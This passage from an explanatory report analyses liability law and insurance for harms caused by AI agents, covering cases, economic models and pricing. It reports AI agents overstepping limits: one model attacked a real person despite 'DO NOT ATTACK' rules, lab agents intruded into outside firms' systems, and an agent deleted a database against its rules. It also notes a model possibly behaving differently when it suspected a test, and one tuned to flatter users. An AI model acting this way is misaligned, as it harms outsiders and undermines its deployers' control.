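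But better instructions might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation, adding as many as 16 pieces of information to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 attacked in every observed run. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added as well, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asked separately, the model usually acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they gave that same answer. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected a test.

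The results suggest that a deployer can't count on a written rule to protect strangers. However, these models ran without the filters that come with the public versions, so the results don't give a rate for commercial products.

Other disclosures in 2026 involved outside organisations whose systems a laboratory's agents had entered during tests:

| Laboratory | Who was affected | Who found out, and when |
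|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source; OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later |
| Anthropic | Outside parties in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed three in July; it found the fourth, from January, in August, and has notified everyone affected |
| Meta | Another company | Meta disclosed it in August |

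*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the OpenAI dates, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the Anthropic dates. At least six months passed between the January incident and its discovery. Victims can't sue anybody if they don't know about an intrusion or where it came from.

The European Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open this month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according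 to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A fine might make a laboratory more careful, but it would go to the public budget and would not compensate Hugging Face.

### Why paying for harm changes how careful a firm is

The standard economic account of liability comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, chiefly in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm decides how much to spend on care, meaning anything that makes an accident less likely, such as testing, narrower permissions or a person who approves risky actions. If it has to pay for all the harm it does, it picks the spending x that minimises

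x + p(x) × H

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and H is the harm. Society as a whole would want to minimise the same sum, so a firm that pays for everything has the right incentive without anyone telling it what to do.

Now let a firm's agent have a 2% chance in a year of doing $5 million of harm to outsiders. For $30,000, the firm can cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm falls from $100,000 to $25,000, a saving of $75,000, so the money is well worth spending. Whether the firm spends it depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for:

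| Firm | Expected payment without care | Expected payment with care | Saving | Spends the $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 | Yes |
| Has only $1 million to lose | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Is rich, but only 30% of harms are traced to it | $30,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 | No |

The small firm's decision makes financial sense for the firm, because bankruptcy limits its loss to $1 million and the other $4 million doesn't enter into its decision. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because it doesn't have the money to pay what a court orders. The rich firm could pay in full, but it expects that most victims will never find out it was responsible.

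In this example, the precaution is worth its cost only if the firm has at least $2 million to lose and there is at least a 40% chance that victims trace the harm to it. Meeting both thresholds may not be enough, because the two problems multiply. A firm with $3 million and a 60% chance of being traced would save only 1.5% × $3 million × 0.6 = $27,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so it skips the precaution too.

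Higher damages can make up for harms that go untraced. If victims trace 30% of harms, a court could multiply each award by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and the firm would again expect to pay for all the harm. This works only if the firm can pay the award, which here would be nearly $17 million.

The table assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it has a stronger incentive to take care, which now removes all of its liability rather than part of it. The rich firm breaks even, because care costs $30,000 and saves it $30,000 in expected payments. The small firm still skips care, because it would save only $20,000.

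Firms also choose how much to use an agent, which Shavell calls the activity level, and here negligence does worse than strict liability. For example, a firm could use agents for three jobs, worth $90,000, $60,000 and $40,000 to it. Each job needs $30,000 of care and still leaves $25,000 of expected harm, so its full cost is $55,000. Under strict liability, the firm takes only the first two jobs. Under negligence, it takes the same care but owes nothing for the remaining accidents, so it takes all three. The third job earns the firm $10,000 but leaves society as a whole $15,000 worse off.

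Courts usually ask how carefully a firm used an agent, though they could in principle ask whether it should have used one for the job at all. Leaving out the second question may matter more for agents than for delivery vans, because a firm can start another hundred agents in an afternoon without hiring anyone.

Nobody is sure what counts as reasonable care with a new technology. AISI had expert staff and still did not foresee that it needed to tell agents to leave strangers alone. After its report, a deployer that gives a similar agent open internet access and no live monitoring will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Public reports therefore raise the standard that later adopters have to meet, even if those adopters never read them.

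### The law as it stands

Negligence is the main legal route for most outsiders. They have to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused damage of a kind the law recognises. Financial loss without injury or property damage often doesn't qualify, particularly when the claimant is a stranger to the deployer. Moffatt could recover such a loss because a company owes its own customers a duty to take care over the information it gives them. A dental patient who misses a morning's work because somebody else's agent deleted an appointment would probably recover nothing.

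Agency law is of limited help with AI agents, because a legal agent is a person who acts for another with their authority, and a program is not a person. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law (2006), a summary that courts often follow, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A deployer therefore can't disclaim responsibility by arguing that its AI agent was acting outside its job, as an employer can with an employee. But an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer was careful, whereas someone harmed by a tool normally has to prove that the firm itself was careless. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) for judging the program's conduct by the standard we'd apply to a reasonable person and holding the people behind it to account,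 which would close much of that gap.

A customer has a simpler claim when the agent makes a contract. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which a program can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. If an airline's agent sold a passenger the cheap fare, the airline would have to explain why the sale didn't count. Moffatt had the harder job of proving negligence because the chatbot only described the fare.

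Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI did so autonomously. This rules out something close to Air Canada's argument, for both vendors and deployers. The law does not create strict liability. Defendants can still argue that they were careful, that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was more to blame. With four companies behind one agent, there will usually be another party to blame.

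Several recent rulings bear on agents, though most settle only whether a case can go ahead:

- In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue the vendor of screening software for discrimination. Employers had handed over to Workday the task of rejecting applicants, so the judge held that Workday could count as their agent in the legal sense. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.
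- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims over a chatbot app after her son's suicide, and allowed claims against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The parties later settled.
- In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (March 2026), a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission but Amazon had not. An appeals court suspended the order later that month.
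- The regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service responsible in 2024 after its software wrongly announced that a company faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. That no employee had seen the notice was no excuse.

The Kiel case is the closest to a stranger's claim against a deployer, because the company had no contract with the service. The reasoning in Amazon's case applies to the gym. If that reasoning survives, Bird's letting his agent use his account did not mean the gym had permitted the agent to do whatever the software allowed.

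The biggest change in Europe is to vendors' liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies through each member state's own law, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so a claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Claimants can sue the manufacturer and also the maker of a defective component, which could be the developer of the model inside an agent. A deployer that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive, but one that sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it can be.

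Only human beings can claim, along with those who take over a person's claim, such as an insurer that has already paid it. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. Most of the losses in the agent cases so far fall outside it:

| Loss from a defective agent | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An injury to a patient | Yes | Personal injury |
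| A person's deleted family photographs | Yes | Data not used for professional purposes |
| A laptop used for both work and home | Yes | The exclusion covers only property used exclusively for work |
| A firm's deleted customer database | No | The firm isn't a human being, and the data is professional |
| A clinic's lost income | No | A business loss |
| An airfare that was too high | No | A purely financial loss |
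| A place on a gym waitlist | No | Neither injury, property nor data |

Neither PocketOS nor its car-rental customers could have used the directive. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside any business, which would probably protect the makers of software like OpenClaw.

For people whose losses do count, the rules on proof may be the most valuable part. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely. In Shavell's terms, these rules raise the share of harms that victims can trace. A manufacturer can't contract out of any of them. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed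 that defence, which stands to benefit early products most.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have helped victims bring negligence claims against deployers as well as vendors. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a European customer in Moffatt's position would have to rely on national law.

### Whether the deployer or the vendor should pay

The first argument for holding deployers liable is that they can often prevent the harm most cheaply, which is also the argument for leaving them with their own losses. They alone also decide how much to use the agent, and they will weigh that decision properly only if they are liable for the harm. On this view Air Canada's case is easy, because the airline knew its own fare rules, could have tested the chatbot against them and could easily afford to pay.

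Making deployers pay alone has two problems. Many are small, and a firm with $1 million to lose will rationally skip precautions against a $5 million harm. Deployers also can't retrain a model that ignores instructions, and the developer has less reason to retrain it if it never pays for harm to strangers. Perez reviewed 1,213 AI incidents and found that nobody stopped the harm in roughly 80% of them. When harm from an agentic system could have been stopped but wasn't, the reason was mostly that the technical means were missing, and building those is usually a vendor's job.

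Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier studied a very similar problem in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005). They found that a product's users alone should pay for the harm they cause with it if they can afford to. If they can't, the manufacturer should pay the shortfall, at least if its customers are much alike.

The earlier example shows how this could work. After a $5 million accident, the small firm pays $1 million and the vendor pays the other $4 million. The vendor expects to pay $80,000 a year for a careless customer (2% of $4 million) and $20,000 for a careful one, so it can charge careful customers $60,000 less. Care also reduces the firm's own expected payments by $15,000. The total benefit to the firm is therefore $75,000, the same as the benefit to everyone combined, so it spends the $30,000 on care.

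Whether the small firm takes the precaution depends on whether the vendor can tell which customers are careful. If the vendor has to charge them all the same, the firm again considers only the $15,000 and skips the precaution. The maker of an agent product is much better placed to tell than a maker of kitchen knives, who has no idea what customers do with them. It sets the default permissions, can require human approval before a deletion, and may be able to see whether a customer has turned that requirement off. A developer whose model is used in another company's product sees less of what customers do, and the author of free software may see none of it.

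When the vendor and the deployer are both large companies, they can mostly move the cost between them by contract, so it matters little which of them the law holds liable. The law matters more when the deployer is small, because a small deployer takes the vendor's standard terms, and its promise to repay the vendor's losses is worth only what the deployer owns.

On balance, the deployer seems to be the right party for a victim to turn to first, and the vendor the right one to cover whatever the deployer can't pay. The vendor also seems directly liable where the model or product did something that no reasonable setup would have prevented, but that will be hard to prove. The AISI investigation needed full transcripts, the models' private reasoning and close cooperation from Anthropic to get as far as it did, and an ordinary claimant would have none of these without a court order.

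### Would liability slow useful adoption?

Liability can lead suppliers to stop selling to firms that depend on them, and the best evidence comes from medicine. Around 1990, American patients injured by jaw implants sued the maker, which went bankrupt, and DuPont, which had supplied a small amount of raw material. Large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patenting in the affected implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own patenting barely changed. Congress protected the suppliers in 1998. A model developer that faced unlimited claims over a customer paying $20 a month might also stop selling to such customers, and the small firms it cut off would have the fewest alternatives.

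Liability can also encourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the same two economists found that American states which limited doctors' liability saw less patenting of medical devices afterwards. Doctors who expect to pay for accidents want safer equipment, which gives inventors a reason to develop it. By the same logic, deployers who pay for harm to strangers would be more willing to buy approval tools, narrower permissions and models that follow instructions.

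A subtler version of the fear is that making firms pay for all the harm they cause would prevent deployments that other firms could learn from. In the dental-software example from the start, the firm came out $20,000 ahead while paying for only a quarter of the $40,000 of expected losses to others. If it had to pay for all of them, it would expect to lose $10,000 and would not deploy the agent. Yet the deployment was worthwhile overall, provided other firms learned from it.

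So full liability could stop a worthwhile experiment. But if the firm would keep the accident quiet, liability should stop the experiment. Exempting early deployers from liability would reward firms that hide their accidents as much as firms that publish them. Paying firms to publish what went wrong, or reducing their damages if they do, would reward only those that had helped others learn. A $15,000 payment would leave the dental firm $5,000 ahead after it had fully compensated every clinic and patient.

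## What insurers exclude, cover and charge for

If the clinics win damages from the dental-software firm, the firm will try to claim the money from its insurer. Its policy may well neither mention nor exclude AI losses, because most business insurance predates AI agents. Lawyers call this silent coverage, and it leaves the insurer carrying a risk it hasn't priced. According to Trout and colleagues, silent coverage made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026.

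Silent coverage costs the policyholder nothing extra, but it's unreliable. Neither side knows whether the policy applies until somebody makes a claim, and they may then have to settle the question in court. The insurer also can't tell how much AI risk it holds or which past claims involved AI. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different firms, but an underwriter who has never asked about agents is probably guessing at how well policyholders manage them.

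### The new exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced three optional forms that remove generative AI from liability cover. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or commits one of a list of other wrongs, such as libel, known as "personal and advertising injury". Carrier Management, a trade publication, gives the scope of each form:

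| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury under general liability cover | General liability cover for harm unrelated to generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Bodily injury and property damage, even if generative AI caused them |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work | The firm's other policies, including general liability |

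ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. This definition includes agents that delete records as well as chatbots that write text.

The new forms would have made little difference to the agent accidents so far. General liability insurance doesn't pay for damage to the policyholder's own business, and ISO's standard wording doesn't treat electronic data as property, so PocketOS could not have claimed for its database under such a policy even without the forms. The forms matter more to a firm whose agent gives a patient the wrong dose or libels someone outside the firm.

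It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed, Trout and colleagues report, but filing a form only gives an insurer the right to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at ISO's parent company, Verisk, told a reporter in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the same reporter that she expected most kinds of policy to adopt some AI exclusion rapidly. But she said insurers might hold back because a policy that excludes something every business uses is hard to sell.

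Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for directors' and professional liability policies, reportedly removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI, or from failing to notice that someone else's material was generated by AI. An accountant who trusted a supplier's AI-written report could apparently lose cover without using AI themselves.

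A firm with several policies may find that insurers have removed a different part of its AI cover from each one. The law firm Fenwick calls this "gap risk" in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* and notes that cover usually depends on what the claimant alleges, not on the technology. A claim that a hiring agent rejected older applicants falls under employment insurance, while a claim that the same agent crashed a client's system falls under professional insurance. Insurers can also reduce cover by narrowing a definition, without adding anything labelled an AI exclusion, and the policyholder may notice only after a loss.

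### Cyber policies when there is no attacker

A firm like PocketOS would look first to cyber insurance, because it commonly pays for the policyholder's own recovery costs and lost income. Fenwick considers it currently the most stable source of cover for AI risks. But most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). An agent can do the same damage without one, using access that its owner gave it.

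PocketOS shows the difficulty, because no outsider was involved and the agent used a key from the firm's own files. Crane had created the key to manage web domains, so using it to delete a database was arguably unauthorised. One could equally argue that the deletion was authorised, because the firm's own software had used the firm's own key. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, and a policyholder with that clause might avoid the argument.

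By August 2026, insurers including Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies. QBE said its cyber policies still cover the losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, such as a hacker getting in through an agent. A firm may not be covered if its agent wipes a database without a hacker being involved. Beazley said it was developing new coverage. Most cyber insurers were clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions, but some executives were discussing one exclusion for losses that a single AI model causes at many organisations and another for expensive decisions made by an agent that is working as designed.

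The second of those would be awkward for deployers, because an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice when it has no instruction against doing so has arguably worked as designed.

### Policies that name AI losses

Affirmative coverage is insurance that explicitly states which AI losses it will pay for. An insurer can add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, or sell it separately. Separate policies had limits of up to $50 million by July 2026, but Trout and colleagues thought the largest deployments would need ten to a hundred times as much. They also called the policies expensive, scarce and often narrow. Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re, through its aiSure product, sell coverage for specific problems, such as a model that performs worse than promised, invents facts or infringes copyright.

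A policy written for agents in small firms goes on sale on 1 January 2027. Its seller is the American insurer Cowbell, and it pays out after an "AI Incident", according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). An incident can be an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing wrong or unsafe output. No hacker is necessary. The covered costs may include:

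- investigating the incident and isolating the agent
- correcting or withdrawing bad output and telling the people who received it
- money the agent paid out wrongly and the firm can't get back
- usage charges that an agent runs up in a loop, or that a thief runs up with stolen credentials

The policy may also pay claims by outsiders over discrimination, copyright, injury or property damage, and some fines where the law allows.

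This definition of an incident fits the PocketOS accident much better than a cyber policy's does. A buyer worried about a similar deletion should still read the contract closely. The announcement mentions deleted records as a danger and promises help with "restoring operations", but its non-exhaustive list of costs doesn't include rebuilding lost data. A firm may also have trouble proving that its agent exceeded its limits if the firm never set any.

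Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, adds that Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. In American insurance, this means state regulators have not approved its wording and prices, and a state guarantee fund normally won't pay claims if the insurer fails. Cowbell will ask how a firm monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what rules govern them. It has published hypothetical claims, such as one in which a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns at outdated rates and the firm faces lawsuits. Neither Bacudo nor Insurance Journal gives a premium or a coverage limit.

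Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, combines insurance with monitoring. It says it lists all of a company's agents, checks each decision against the company's rules, blocks any that break them and insures the remaining risk (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). This is Harbor's own description of a product it only recently began to promote.

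There is slightly better evidence on what buyers would pay than on what insurers charge. Over two-thirds of business leaders in a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, said they would accept premiums at least 10% higher for dedicated generative AI cover. This is weak evidence of how much insurers could charge, because people say they would pay more in surveys than they agree to in negotiations.

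### From the questionnaire to the claim

To underwrite a risk, an insurer decides whether to accept it and on what terms. Trout and colleagues wrote the fullest plan for underwriting agents, but Trout and two co-authors have a conflict of interest. They work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells agent insurance and certification and maintains AIUC-1, one of the standards that the plan compares. The plan discloses this and lists AIUC-1's drawbacks, and other co-authors checked the comparison. But its recommendation that insurers reward firms for adopting a robust standard could bring AIUC business.

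Suppose the dental-software firm applies for cover. The insurer first asks, in a questionnaire, whether the agent recommends changes or makes them, how often a person checks its work, who is responsible for it and whether that person understands it. One useful test is the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and sending messages out or making important changes. The firm's agent fails this test because it reads bug reports from clinics, sees patients' bookings and can alter the live database.

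A questionnaire can only collect what the applicant knows. Crane would have answered in good faith that the agent couldn't delete the live database.

An audit against a standard is meant to catch such mistakes. AIUC-1, first released in 2025, covers agents built on language models and lists specific safeguards, such as filters that check an answer against its sources. A certified firm must also pass an outside party's tests every quarter, and AIUC revises the standard just as often. The older ISO 42001 standard (from the International Organization for Standardization, not the insurers' ISO) requires reliability testing but sets no passing score. An AIUC-1 audit of PocketOS might have found the stray key, but it wouldn't have covered instant deletion at Railway, because the standard doesn't cover the cloud host or the model developer.

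The insurer then wants tests of the agent itself, and different tests answer different questions:

| Test | What the testers do | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give many systems the same tasks | How this one compares with others |
| Performance evaluation | Simulate the firm's own work | How often the agent fails in normal use |
| Red teaming | Attack the agent or try to trick it | How bad a failure could be |
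| Chaos testing | Break one part on purpose | Whether the rest contains the damage |

If the insurer accepts the firm, it sets a price and continues to monitor the firm. The agent's maker may replace the model halfway through the year, leaving the insurer with a risk it never assessed. Trout and colleagues want model developers and cloud companies to supply insurers with data on which model version a customer's agents run on, whether the safety filters are on and how often the agents take high-impact actions such as moving money. Car insurers similarly use devices that record how people drive. A deployer may reasonably hesitate to let its supplier share this data with its insurer.

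After an accident, someone has to stop the agent before anyone can value the loss. The insurer then reconstructs the agent's actions from logs and decides whether the policy covers the cause. This decision will be hardest where the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, an exclusion the blueprint recommends for now. To apply it, an investigator may have to rerun the same instructions on the model alone and check what the product maker and deployer added to it, and few claims are large enough to justify that expense.

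The exclusion would also leave deployers bearing the risk they can least control. When an agent ignores its written rules, as happened at PocketOS, an insurer with such a clause could attribute this to a fault in the model and refuse to pay.

### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers normally price a risk from records of earlier claims, and for agents they have very few. The basic calculation is still simple:

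premium = (U × r × S + A) / (1 − m)

U is how much the firm uses the agent, r is the number of incidents per unit of use, S is the average loss per incident, A is a charge for the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once (accumulation risk), and m is the insurer's profit margin.

Suppose an agent does 20,000 tasks a year, one task in 100,000 causes an insured loss, and the average loss is $50,000. The expected annual loss is 20,000 × 1/100,000 × $50,000 = $10,000. If the insurer adds an accumulation charge of $2,000 and keeps a margin of 20% of the premium, the annual premium is ($10,000 + $2,000) / 0.8 = $15,000.

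The formula in Trout and colleagues multiplies the expected loss by a factor for accumulation risk rather than adding a charge. It also includes factors for the system's design and the firm's industry. Multiplying by 1.2 gives the same $15,000 here. But a careful firm with few accidents of its own may depend on the same model as everyone else, so a charge that shrinks with its ordinary losses could be too small. Adding the charge separately avoids this.

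Under both versions, insurers reward safeguards they can verify. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections.

The hard number to find is r. Performance tests can supply an estimate, but measuring rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If an agent completes n test tasks without a failure, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean runs on tasks that resemble the firm's real work, and testers need to start again if the model changes enough to make the old results unreliable. An insurer that sees only 1,000 clean runs can rule out failure rates much above one in 333, but at that rate the firm above would still have up to 60 incidents a year instead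 of one every five years.

Insurers can sometimes rely on judgement when they lack loss data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government study estimated one per 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. However, they had engineers who inspected the plants, and reactors don't change the way AI agents do, whose behaviour can shift every few months when the underlying model is updated.

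### Using scenarios in place of claims

One way to price agents without past claims is to look at what they do. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) uses the trace, the log of every action an agent takes during a task. Fixed rules score each action on whether it is reversible, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent. Reversibility comes first, so an action that only reads a file scores zero, however sensitive the file. The method converts the combined score into a probability of loss, takes the size of the loss from a scenario, and uses 31 public incidents to check that the amounts are plausible.

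In their worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then runs a change on a company's live database without a trial run. It takes ten actions, six of them merely reading, and the database change accounts for nearly all the risk. The method gives a 22.1% chance of loss and assumes that $29,200 is at stake, so the expected loss is $6,453. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. The premium is then

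1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324.

No sensible firm would pay that price for one task. The paper elsewhere assumes that a human review costs this kind of software company about $80, and its own rule would have stopped the agent before the database change. The example therefore supports having an engineer review the change first.

The numbers also depend heavily on assumptions. The 22.1% comes from a default formula for turning scores into probabilities, not from a count of how often such database changes fail. In a simulated set of customers, charging everyone the same produced an average error of $17,700, and pricing from traces cut it to $569. But the simulation generated both the traces and the expected losses from the same hidden probability of failure, so the traces were bound to predict the losses well. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels on real coding traces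 unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues accept much of this and present the results as evidence about which pricing methods work better, not as rates to charge.

The method is still useful to an insurer with no claims to study, because every assumption is visible and can be replaced with real data later. It also points underwriters to what each firm allows its agent to do, since two firms using the same agent can present very different risks if only one lets it change a live database.

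### When one fault hits everyone

Insurance works because accidents usually happen to different people at different times. If a thousand deployers each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, ten will have a loss on average, and their insurer expects to pay $10 million. The standard deviation measures how far a year's actual losses typically are from that average.

If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is

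$1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million.

An insurer with $20 million available could pay every claim in more than 99 years out of 100. Now suppose all the deployers use one model, and the only danger is a fault in it that hits all of them at once. Each still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the expected total is still $10 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is

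1,000 × $1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99.5 million,

or about 32 times as much.

A larger pool of customers makes the average loss per customer more predictable in the independent case, but not in the shared case, where every new customer adds another $1 million to the same disaster. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is any chance of a shared event that changes the expected loss per customer, the uncertainty from that event remains however many customers the insurer has.

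Past claims can also be misleading here. The insurer has an 82% chance of paying nothing for twenty years, in which case its managers may well conclude they are charging too much.

The real market is somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues estimate that three model developers account for over 80% of deployments, and elsewhere give the same figure as their share of the market in which businesses buy access to models. The two measures needn't match, because one big customer may buy as much as hundreds of small ones. Suppose that each of the three serves 267 of the thousand deployers, that each has a 1% chance of a fault that hits all its customers, and that the other 199 deployers have independent losses. The standard deviation is then about $46 million, roughly fifteen times the figure when all losses are independent. Having three suppliers instead of one reduces the standard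 deviation by only about half.

This calculation makes the suppliers look worse than they are, since a fault rarely affects every customer in the same way. Each developer runs several models, and many product makers keep a second developer's model ready in case the first fails. A spare model works well for an outage but much less well when a model makes errors that nobody notices at first, because the records may be gone before anyone switches.

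Some faults have already been shared by many deployers. In 2025 OpenAI changed a widely used model to make it more agreeable, then withdrew the change within about a week after users found that it flattered them and encouraged delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that exposed customer data in every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce product. As of July 2026, no shared fault had caused a major loss. A problem at a cloud host could also cause losses at many firms at once. So could a court ruling, since one judgment can make thousands of firms liable for something they all do.

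Insurers currently protect themselves by excluding failures of the underlying models and keeping coverage limits low. They could instead charge more. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, a premium with a heavy charge for extreme losses covered the insurer's costs in 79.8% of trials, compared with 4.5% for a simpler formula. Fewer customers bought at that price, and an insurer that fell short in a fifth of its years would still need a lot of capital or reinsurance.

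### Whether insurance makes deployers more careful

An insurer that can't tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge them the same. If half its customers have expected losses of $2,000 and half $18,000, it must charge at least $10,000, and the careful half may go without insurance. If they do, the price rises to $18,000 for those who remain. Economists call this adverse selection. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation, where firms using agents for low-risk work left a flat-priced scheme and the price rose towards the cost of insuring financial work.

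Audits and tests reduce this problem by letting careful firms prove it. They also help with moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay.

The deployer in the earlier example had good reason to spend $1,000 on backups and narrower permissions, which cut its chance of losing $500,000 from 2% to 0.2%. If insurance covered the whole loss at a fixed price, the deployer would gain nothing from these precautions. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, restores some of the incentive. With a $50,000 deductible, the precautions save the deployer 1.8% × $50,000 = $900 a year, so the deductible would have to be about $56,000 to cover their cost. An insurer that can check the precautions can do better by taking up to $9,000 off the premium of any firm that has them.

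None of this gives the model's developer a reason to improve the model. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, but only with the rights its customer had. If the host's contract with the deployer caps damages at $6,000, the insurer can recover at most $6,000 from the host. The rest of the loss passes to other deployers through their premiums. Insurance sold to deployers therefore spreads the cost of a bad model among the people who use it, unless insurers collectively become important enough to demand changes from vendors.

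Whether insurers reduce harm in practice is disputed, and cyber insurance is the closest test. Trout and colleagues point to a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. They also note that the gap between the best and worst cyber insurers, measured by claims as a share of premiums, widened sharply during the ransomware surge of 2020, and argue that better pricing alone can't explain it. But insurers choose their customers, and firms that buy cyber cover may have been better protected to begin with. An insurer that turns away weak applicants improves its own results without making anybody safer. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers can improve security.

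In the trace study, charging accurate premiums did not change the size of the worst losses, because a premium only changes who bears a loss. Those losses fell when the system stopped risky actions for review. On 1,000 real coding traces, reviewing 18.8% of tasks reduced the worst losses as much as a panel of AI reviewers that stopped 51.3%, though the losses were again estimates.

### Whether insurers share what they learn

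The best-known case of insurers spreading safety knowledge is the anaesthesiologists' Closed Claims Project. American anaesthesiologists faced steeply rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, and their professional society began the project in the mid-1980s. Insurers let the project's reviewers read the files of closed cases only, so a review could not interfere with a lawsuit. The reviewers, themselves anaesthesiologists, recorded on a standard form what had happened to each patient and whether better monitoring might have prevented it.

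Each hospital sees few disasters, but the pooled files showed the same ones recurring, particularly patients whose lack of oxygen went unnoticed. The project published the patterns, but the insurers' files stayed confidential. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices. Trout and colleagues report that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s, and that deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000.

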